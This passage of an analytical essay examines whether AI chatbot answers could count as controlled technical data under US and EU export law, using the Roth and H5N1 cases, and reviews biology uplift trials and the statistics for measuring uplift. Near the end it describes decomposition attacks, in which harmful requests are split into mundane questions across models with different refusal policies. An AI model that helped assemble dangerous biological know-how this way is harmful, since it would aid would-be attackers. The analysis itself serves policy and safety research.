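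Roth later wanted to replace Dai with Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian student. An administrator sent Roth to the university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon. Roth told Witherspoon that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. Witherspoon concluded that the data were controlled and warned Roth not to take anything from Phase II on his coming trip to China. In May 2006 Roth went to China to lecture, carrying a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports and a laptop. The laptop held controlled information from Boeing in a separate proposal to a Pentagon research agency. While there, he had Dai email him a paper with Phase II data through a Chinese professor's account.

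A jury convicted Roth on one count of conspiracy, fifteen of illegal export and one of wire fraud. On appeal he argued that the data could not relate to a defense article, because the next tests would use a commercially available aircraft and he had left before anyone fitted an actuator to any aircraft. The judges disagreed, reasoning that the ITAR's definition of technical data covers information required for design and development, so it applies to every stage of a military project, and that the final goal of this project was a military drone. They did not discuss the fundamental research exclusion. The opinion mentions Roth's claim that the work was public, but only as something he told Witherspoon.

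The Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR, makes it a crime to violate its provisions "willfully". Roth also argued on appeal that the jury should have been told the government must prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The court held that he only had to know his conduct was unlawful. The jury still could not convict him for an honest mistake, because the trial judge had told it that negligence, or a good faith belief that the conduct was lawful, was not enough. Roth could hardly claim such a belief after Witherspoon's warning. He tried to take the point to the Supreme Court, and Export Law Blog called the outcome "pretty much the end of the road" for him.

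The judges justified this standard by distinguishing arms exports from tax offences, which an ordinary person might commit by accident. They reasoned that only "educated parties with atypical access" to military systems and data could export defense articles. That was a fair assumption about a defence contractor in 2006. It is less secure if a public chatbot can generate technical data, because someone with no special access could then receive it and forward it to a friend abroad. The judges were not thinking about people in that position, although such a person would probably not be guilty of a crime under *Roth* because they would have no idea that the conduct was unlawful.

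The court upheld Roth's conviction for exporting the proposal because carrying it out of the country was enough, even though no one opened the files on the flash drive or the laptop during the trip. The government did not have to show that Dai, Nourgostar or anyone in China could build a better actuator as a result. An uplift test might have led to the same verdict, since it would measure how much the proposal could help a reader, whether or not anyone had read it. But prosecutors would have needed engineers to attempt the task with and without the document, whereas at the actual trial a Defense Department witness testified about the nature of the data.

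### The H5N1 papers

The scientists in the dispute over H5N1 bird flu had worked in the open, unlike Roth, whose project carried restrictions from the start. They ran into export control when they tried to publish. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had funding from the US National Institutes of Health to study how the virus might evolve to spread between people. In September 2011 he announced that his team had produced a form that passed through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had reached a similar result. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

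The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the panel voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the panel thought the journals should remove the details others would need to replicate the experiments, because the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. Certain authorised researchers would still receive those details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

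Both groups reluctantly agreed. *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo*, a 2012 report from the Boston broadcaster GBH, explains that once the scientists had accepted limits on distribution, their work lost the exemption for basic research and became subject to American and Dutch export controls. Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, told GBH that the exemption is valid only "as long as you are freely and openly sharing the results".

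Redaction was meant to make the papers safer. American law did not control the details while the authors intended to publish them. Once the authors agreed to share them only with vetted experts, a message containing them to one of those experts abroad could become a controlled export, even though the facts in the manuscripts had not changed. BIS's 2016 wording on voluntary government review might protect such a message today if it followed the reviewers' conditions, but the wording doesn't clearly extend to details that the authors never intend to make public.

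In March 2012, the American advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, although a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government, however, maintained in a letter that month that anyone transferring detailed information about the virus needed an export licence. Submitting the manuscript to *Science* would be an export because highly pathogenic H5 viruses were on the European Union's control list and the journal has its offices in the United States. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes this as the first time a European government had required a permit before a scientist could submit a paper to an international journal.

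Fouchier regarded the demand as censorship and, according to GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012), worried about setting a precedent. He considered submitting the paper without permission, at the risk of up to six years in prison. He applied under protest on 24 April, and the government granted the licence three days later.

In deciding whether to grant the licence, officials considered how the paper might help a reader. Fouchier and two colleagues argued that people with bad intentions did not need the manuscript, because others had already published methods for making similar viruses. The dissenting members of the American advisory board thought the paper would enable misuse in the near term. Enemark points out that even if the facts were available elsewhere, a paper collects and explains them, which would otherwise take a reader time and skill.

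This was an argument about uplift, with the existing literature as the baseline, although nobody involved used the word in its experimental sense or had measurements. Enemark notes that officials lacked undisputed data on the risks and benefits and had to rely on the subjective judgements of experts from different fields. A direct test would have compared scientists who had the full manuscript with scientists who had a redacted one, but no responsible laboratory could have done this with the actual virus. The result would have affected only whether Fouchier should get a licence. He needed one because the virus was on a list and the government thought no exemption applied.

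### Basic scientific research in the Dutch courts

The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. EU law exempted information in the public domain and "basic scientific research". Enemark quotes the definition of such research as work undertaken principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept this exemption.

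Fouchier's lawyer relied on both exemptions, arguing that the methods were well known and that the team had only wanted to understand how the virus passes between mammals. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the study went beyond known methods because the team had selected and described particular genetic changes, and it treated *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as evidence of novelty. Journals seldom accept papers with nothing new in them, so on this reasoning few original papers could rely on the public domain exemption before publication.

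CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that, in deciding whether the work was basic research, the court considered making the virus airborne "a practical goal". The court also held that judges should read the exemptions strictly and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic. It reasoned that states could not otherwise meet their duty under a UN Security Council resolution to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

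The reasoning on practical goals is open to question. Nearly every experiment has an immediate goal, such as growing a crystal or breeding a strain of mouse, which scientists pursue to learn something. If producing the object under study counts as a practical aim, very little experimental biology is basic. But Fouchier had weakened his own case. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on the Dutch biosecurity code of conduct, recalls that Fouchier called the work fundamental in the legal debate but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Enemark sees a general temptation for scientists to call a project applied to win funding and basic to avoid export control.

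An appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside in June or July 2015 (accounts differ) without deciding whether the research was basic. It held that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, and so had suffered no damage that a court could remedy. Van der Bruggen thought most people would keep assuming they needed a licence. A scientist who wanted a ruling on whether their research was basic would have to sue before applying for a licence or after being refused one.

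Under American law, the purpose of the work would have mattered much less. Directive 189 and the ITAR both define fundamental research to include applied research, and the EAR's definition doesn't require researchers to lack a practical aim. An American scientist with the same goal could qualify by being free to publish. As a compromise, Enemark suggests a permit that would let a scientist send sensitive findings to a named list of experts instead of publishing them. This would give European governments an alternative to full publication or censorship, but an American scientist who agreed to such a list could lose the fundamental research exclusion.

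The Dutch approach still depended on the virus's legal category, not on how much the paper would help anyone. Fouchier told CIDRAP News that the ruling would not affect his planned work on H7N9, another bird flu virus that had infected 135 people in China that year, because H7N9 was not on the EU list. A paper about making H7N9 more transmissible might have been as useful to an attacker as the paper in his two-year dispute. European universities still have difficulty applying export controls to academic work, according to Héau (2025), a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who warns that new research security requirements could add to the difficulty.

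### Could a model developer claim the exclusion?

Suppose the chatbot in the opening example gave its user new information that is peculiar to producing a listed toxin. The answer is not published, so the company needs another reason to treat it as uncontrolled. The company might argue that the answer arose during fundamental research.

The best case for applying the EAR's fundamental research exclusion to model output involves a scientist on an open project. The exclusion covers whatever arises during the research, and it doesn't require a human author or a university. If the scientist had thought of the same idea unaided, she could have discussed it with foreign colleagues. It seems odd to control the idea because a model suggested it, when scientists already use software to analyse data and design experiments. The argument is strongest if she runs a downloaded model on her own computer,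 because no outside party is then sending her anything and the model is a laboratory tool like any other.

A company that runs the model on its own servers looks more like a supplier. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that someone releases to researchers to help with their work, and a company that sends a scientist a production method appears to be doing that. The company could reply that the method did not exist until she asked for it, so it had no controlled technology to release. But a consultant's report doesn't exist until a client orders it either, and an export office could reasonably treat a confidential report as an input to the project. BIS has not said which comparison it would accept.

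Most users are not doing research, and their conversations produce no results that anyone would publish. A company might describe its whole service as research, since AI developers study how people use their models and publish some of what they find. But those publications are about the behaviour of models and users, and the technical content of a dangerous answer normally stays in a private log. If the company decides to keep the answer private because it is dangerous, that restriction makes the information subject to the EAR under section 734.8. The H5N1 researchers faced the same problem when they agreed to withhold their methods.

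The company would also struggle to establish the facts about a user's work. A university can read the contract behind a project, but a chatbot's developer sees only what the user types. The same answer might be excluded for a user in an open laboratory but controlled for one working under a confidentiality agreement, and either user could claim to be in the open laboratory.

Under the ITAR, the company has almost no argument for the fundamental research exclusion because it is not an accredited institution of higher learning. A university that built its own model and used it in open research would have a stronger argument, although as the University of South Florida reads the rule, the exclusion might not cover even that university's unpublished results. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on the exclusion under either regime, though a scientist who uses the model in open research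 sometimes could, at least under the EAR.

Measured uplift would not change any of these answers under present law. If Congress or BIS introduced an uplift threshold, they would have to decide whether it took priority over the fundamental research exclusion. If the exclusion took priority, a model's answer to a scientist in an open laboratory could remain uncontrolled however much it helped. If the threshold took priority, a university that accepted no restrictions and planned to publish everything could still need a licence before a foreign student read the model's output. The government would then be restricting unclassified academic research because of its content, as it did at the conferences that led to Directive 189.

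## What uplift trials in biology have measured

If Congress or BIS adopted an uplift threshold, officials would need measured success rates to compare with it. Only a few research groups have produced any. Some studied beginners and others people with doctorates, but nearly all asked participants for written answers or plans, because a laboratory trial takes much longer to organise.

### Ratios, differences and sample sizes

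Researchers usually report uplift as the difference, *a* − *b*, or the ratio, *a* / *b*, where *b* is still the success rate with the baseline resources and *a* is now the rate with access to a whole model. Some papers instead give an odds ratio, which divides the successes per failure in the group with the model by the successes per failure in the baseline group, and is easy to mistake for the ordinary ratio. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare, but an increase from 50 to 80 percent is a ratio of 1.6 and an odds ratio of 4.

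Every such figure comes from a limited number of people, so researchers report it with a range called a confidence interval. If they repeated the study 100 times and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval each time, about 95 of those intervals would contain the true value. If the interval for a ratio includes 1, the model may have had no effect.

The Los Alamos pilot had only ten participants, too few to show much about whether the model helped. Three of five people succeeded with the model and one of five without it, a ratio of 3 and a difference of 40 percentage points. If the model had made no difference, dividing the same ten people at random would still have favoured the model group by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that the gap narrowed after second attempts, to four in five with the model and three in five without, but their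 description of those attempts adds up to only two in five without. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably raised success rates in both groups.

The Los Alamos researchers think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for formal hypothesis testing to make sense in such studies, so they don't regard the small sample as the main problem. They recommend dividing a procedure into segments and having every participant attempt each one, even after failing the previous one.

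For a trial that does test a hypothesis, the sample needed depends heavily on how rare success is. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed with the internet and a model doubles this to 10 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80 percent power, and a 5 percent risk of reporting an effect that isn't there. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

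*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*b*(1 − *b*) + *a*(1 − *a*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With these success rates, *n* is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. If the model instead doubled success from 20 to 40 percent, about 80 per group would be enough. The organisers therefore have to guess the success rates before they recruit anyone, and a bad guess can leave them with a trial that is too small.

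### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes the largest laboratory trial so far. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it for Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attended four-hour laboratory sessions five days a week. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

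The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools for the second group, including the AI summaries in search results. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off, so safeguards are unlikely to explain a poor result. The scientists who judged the participants' samples did not know which group had produced each sample.

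Staff told the participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own methods and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus stood in for the core of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers had registered completion of all three as their main outcome before the trial began.

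Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Judged by the ratio, the trial looks inconclusive, since the models might have cut a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. The difference between the rates is less uncertain, at −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −10 to +7 points by a standard approximation. A regulator who cared about how many extra people could do this work would learn more from the trial than one who cared about the ratio, because even doubling a very small success rate adds few people.

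Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rate for each task. The table adds the differences and ratios calculated from these rates.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | +14 | 1.25 |
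| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | −3 | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | +4 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 | 0.79 |

The models helped most with RNA by the ratio of success rates, and most with growing cells by the difference between them. None of these results is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells is close. That result is significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, where 80 percent succeeded with models and 62.5 percent without. But this comparison leaves out everyone who gave up, and the two groups may have lost different kinds of people. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

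Because so few people had finished, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks, treating the tasks as related so that results on one could sharpen the estimate for another. They estimated that a novice with models is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Both figures are higher than the 0.79 the researchers observed because the analysis draws on the individual tasks, and the model group did better on most of those. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it should carry less weight than the outcome they had registered beforehand.

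The model group's partial progress was a clearer sign that the models helped. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached each step except the last one in assembling DNA. Some of those who got further might have finished with a few more weeks, so the eight-week trial may understate how much the models help someone willing to keep working.

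The participants' behaviour helps explain why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Four in ten people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, though much of the work involved judging by eye whether something looked right. But heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users. When assembling DNA, people with models placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Over the eight weeks, people with models became somewhat less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

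Hong and colleagues acknowledge that, given the success rate they saw in the internet group, their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have been plenty. The tasks were also easier than a real project, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and its contents, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous process. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that a model could enable.

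### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. The forecasters expected an uplift of 15 percentage points, but the trial found none.

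The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. They overestimated what beginners could do with or without AI, perhaps because experts forget how hard the basics were to learn. The superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8 and 16 percent. The ranking is uncertain because each group was so small, but it is a reason to be careful with expert opinion about what a text would enable a stranger to do. Officials had little besides such opinion to rely on when they handled the H5N1 papers.

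The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. Among those who answered a second survey after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with models and 5 percent without, the median rose to 0.7 percent. Most of them evidently think that novices' laboratory skills affect the risk, but that a fivefold improvement in those skills would raise it less than fivefold. They predicted that 7 percent of the model group would finish in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

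### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues published a study in the same month with a very different result. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one longer task each under one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

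Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.5, and the difference is about 12 percentage points. The interval's lower limit of 2.63 is just above the upper limit of 2.62 in the Active Site trial, but this is a coincidence because the two figures measure different things.

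The gains were large on some difficult material. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, novices with models scored 28 percent and those without scored 5 percent. Experts using the internet scored 22 percent, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, so the scores don't show that the models made novices better virologists than the experts.

The models gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology design exercise in which everyone received the published paper describing the underlying method. People with models scored 53 percent and people without them 58 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing over the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from finding and gathering public information, which existing export control law mostly does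 not control. But this is only one task, the organisers accidentally left out part of its instructions, and some models refused to answer.

Refusals seem to have been rare in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, who report that 89.6 percent of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. They based this on what participants wrote, so the figure counts anyone who didn't mention a problem as having had none. It is still striking for people with no biological training using commercial models.

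The study has weaknesses that could inflate its result. Participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found some of the questions and their answers online, so the researchers ended one set early. People in the comparison group could also have used a model in secret. The researchers reply that most participants in the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers.

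### Why the results differ

Both groups of researchers offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models themselves don't explain the gap. Both also recruited people with little or no laboratory experience. The tasks differed much more. In the computer-based study, participants had to produce written answers, which a model can do by itself. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the responses of people with models often contained text that a model had evidently written, so their result partly measures the models' own performance. In the Active Site laboratory, participants had to use what the models wrote to do physical work with cells and DNA.

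A mistake in a laboratory can also prevent later work. A participant who could not keep cells alive could not attempt the virus task, whereas a wrong answer to one question in a set does not affect the others. The computer-based study also had far more successes to count, because each person in its smaller cohort answered many questions, while only nine people in the whole Active Site trial achieved its main outcome.

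Benchmarks and laboratory trials show the same contrast. Before the Active Site trial began, o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks overstate the help a novice would get, because experts write the questions in technical language. Unlike an expert, a novice may be unable to word a question precisely or notice when the model's reply is wrong.

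When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it similarly found that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Some errors become apparent only when someone is at the equipment. In early trials at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could take video and speech repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none.

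Alternatively, the trial may have understated what the models could do because its participants used them badly. They had four hours of training, and someone who had worked with AI for a year might have got more out of the same models. Developers can also add software that lets a model plan its work and use other tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, notes that these additions can make a system more capable than the model alone and can unlock help that the model alone would refuse. Both explanations are probably partly true, and neither trial was designed to separate them. The choice between them matters a great deal for an export control rule, because the models of mid-2025 gave novices a large advantage in written answers but little or no detectable advantage in completed laboratory work.

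### Trials with trained biologists

The earliest well-known uplift studies date from 2024. RAND asked small teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a model as well, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Participants used models with ordinary safeguards, and refusals hindered them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave the biologists a research version that would answer sensitive questions. The biologists' accuracy on written tasks rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Both studies used models so much weaker than today's that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

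Since then, most published trials by developers have come from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic, so it evidently did not count OpenAI's older study. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's novice trials contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

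Anthropic later tested people with doctorates in biology. It asked them to write a full laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, with or without a model whose safeguards had been removed. Graders scored the protocols and counted "critical failures" of 18 possible kinds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the tests done before release, reports that people with the model scored 1.97 times as high as people with only the internet. This was just short of the doubling that Anthropic had named in advance as an important signal. The ratios for the earlier Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were 1.82 and 1.32.

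This ratio compares average scores, not the shares of people who succeeded. The protocols written with Opus 4.5 still contained 5.8 critical failures on average, and Anthropic says a single one would probably have ruined the attempt. Under the test set out at the start, a regulator would count the participants who wrote a working protocol. Given these averages, there may have been none in either group, in which case the uplift would be zero even though scores nearly doubled. But a regulator who waited for a working protocol would get no warning from the rising scores.

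The 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview used the same kind of task. Twelve biologists used the new model, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and six used only the internet. Each had 16 hours to work. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet group and averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two people had at least four critical failures. The model averaged 4.0 critical failures when it worked alone with extra software tools, so the biologists do not seem to have added much.

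Comparisons between these trials are unreliable. Participants using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful for this task, but the Opus 4.5 participants also had four days to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 participants had three. With about ten people in each group, one or two unusually careful biologists could account for much of the gap. Anthropic notes that differences in conditions may explain some of the results. It also acknowledges that even a perfect protocol leaves much of the problem unsolved, because the laboratory work is difficult for experts too.

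Other Anthropic exercises measure uplift without a comparison group. In one, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped. They found no plan both heavily assisted and likely to succeed. Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, a baseline that no longer applies to anyone with a search engine. This suits a safety assessment because the company wants to know how far AI as a whole has changed the danger. In an export control case, the same baseline would count as uplift any help that a person could now get from many other models.

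Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a more elaborate exercise. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced AI user, planned a catastrophic scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. A separate, very small chemistry trial did have a comparison group. Seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet, and Anthropic reports significant uplift.

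The most suggestive result came from a benign exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, designed a strategy to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that the work, which the teams did in 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But no team worked without the model, so the estimate of the time saved rests on the graders' judgment. Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists for Mythos 5.1, and the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

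Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". For biology, the human evidence in the system card is mostly expert ratings and exercises in which every participant had the model. That may well be enough for a company deciding how cautious to be, but it would be weak support for a legal finding, because a defendant could ask what the same people would have achieved without the model and nobody could point to a comparison group.

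None of these trials put experienced biologists in a laboratory and compared their work with and without a model. Such a trial would fit the legal definition of "required" technology better than a novice trial does. It would also cover the group in which the danger may appear first, since experienced biologists have less to learn. These trials would be hard to run because experts are expensive and difficult to recruit, and because success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

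### Keeping trials up to date

A trial's results can be out of date before they are published. Four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site participants were still working, and the models tested were eight months old when the paper came out. A co-author of the trial drew lessons from this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot run a long trial for each one. The co-author proposed instead running large trials of several models about twice a year, and using them to check whether quicker benchmarks can be trusted.

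Uplift trials are limited more by a shortage of people who can run them than by money. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. Once organisers have recruited the participants, letting them use another model adds little to the cost.

In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Its human tests of Mythos 5.1 were the plant exercise and sessions in which experts and non-experts probed the model for dangerous help. On an uplift scale from 0 to 4, the biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2, which means it saved them meaningful time. One chemist rated it 0 and two others rated it 3. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude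 Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers urged Anthropic to expand its human tests and conduct independent risk assessments.

If trials ran twice a year, people would use some models for months before anyone measured their uplift. The METR author thinks this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A company cannot tighten safeguards on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

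## Whether a trial result can classify a single answer

Suppose a trial had found a large uplift for the model in the opening example. The company would know that people with the model did better, on average, than people without it, but not whether the answer in its log contributed to that result. In the Active Site trial, people with models typed an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the eight weeks. The trial measured the combined effect of all the replies, including wrong ones and ones that nobody acted on, while a licensing officer might be looking at just one reply.

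The organisers could not even isolate the models' effect on any one of the five tasks. Participants chose what to work on and when, and some tasks opened only after they had finished another. Hong and colleagues warn that each task's results reflect these choices as well as the models' effect. Measuring the effect of a single reply would require a different kind of experiment.

### Output-level uplift

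In that experiment, researchers would give one group the answer itself and leave the other group without it. The resulting change in success is the output-level uplift of the answer *x*, the quantity that the proposed test would compare with a threshold:

*u*(*x*) = *p*(*B* + *x*) − *p*(*B*)

Here *B* is the baseline resources, and *p* is the share of people who complete the task with whatever is in the brackets. The task, the group of people and the baseline must be the same in both terms.

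The baseline is the easiest of these to manipulate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI companies' chemical and biological safety tests, warns that designing a comparison group can involve "many degrees of freedom". Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people planned a virus reconstruction with either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection wanted to know how much risk releasing Beam would add, so the rival was a sensible baseline. But in such a comparison, an answer that Kimi K3 would also have given provides no uplift, even if nobody could have found it with a search engine. A company hoping to show that its answers were uncontrolled would choose the strongest rival model as the baseline.

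### One answer in a five-step task

Suppose a task has five steps, and a novice with the baseline resources has a 0.5 probability of succeeding at each, independently of the others. The novice's chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent. If one answer raises the probability at one step to 0.9, the chance of finishing rises to 0.9 × 0.5⁴, or 5.6 percent. The same answer helps an expert less at that step, raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.95.

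| Reader | Without the answer | With the answer | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.1% | 5.6% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Expert | 59.0% | 62.3% | 3.3 | 1.06 |

The answer helps the novice much more than the expert when the benefit is measured as a ratio, but less when it is measured as a difference. A threshold of 3 percentage points would make the answer controlled if the test used experts, but not if it used novices. A threshold of a 1.5-fold increase would reverse these results.

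The other steps cancel out of the ratio, so the novice's ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 whether the task has five steps or fifty. Researchers could therefore test the answer on one step alone, if they split the task into segments as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. By the usual formula for sample size, they would need roughly 17 novices per group to detect a rise from 50 to 90 percent on that step, compared with about 1,050 per group to detect the rise from 3.1 to 5.6 percent in the whole task. An expert trial fits the legal word "required" better than a novice one, but it would need about 430 experts per group even for the single step.

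In practice, steps are seldom independent. A careful person tends to do well at all of them, and poor work at one step may cause a failure later. The ratio would also stay at 1.8 if another step were practically impossible for novices, even though hardly anyone would finish with or without the answer.

### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose the novice asks five questions, one about each step, and each answer raises the chance of success at that step from 0.5 to 0.9.

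| Answers read | Chance of finishing | Added by the latest answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | |
| 1 | 5.6% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 18.2% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 32.8% | 14.6 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 26.2 |

If researchers tested each answer on people who had not seen the others, each would add 2.5 percentage points to the success rate. A threshold of 10 points would control none of them, although together they add 56. If the researchers instead counted the earlier answers as part of the baseline, the fourth and fifth would exceed the threshold. The legal status of five equally informative answers would then depend on the order in which the user asked for them. Measuring the ratio avoids this problem, because each answer multiplies the success rate by 1.8 in any order. But a rule that controlled only answers that at least doubled the success rate would miss all five, even though together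 they make success about 19 times as likely.

People could exploit this deliberately. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes decomposition attacks, in which someone replaces a clearly harmful request with a series of mundane technical questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) warns that people can gather harmful information by systematically questioning several models with different refusal policies. If different companies run those models, each would see only part of the series. A student working through a textbook chapter might ask many of the same questions, so such a series is weak evidence of bad intent.

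### Teaching and troubleshooting

Coaching on routine steps can give more uplift than details specific to a listed organism, as the earlier comparison with the EAR's definition showed. Participants' own reports suggest the same. When Zhang and colleagues asked novices which kind of help from the models had been most useful, 35 percent chose conceptual explanations, 25 percent chose finding information and 12 percent chose detecting errors. Conceptual explanations are usually the least controlled thing a model can write about biology. Officials could exempt general teaching from an uplift rule, but then somebody would have to read each answer and decide whether it was general, which is the kind of judgement the measurement was supposed to replace.

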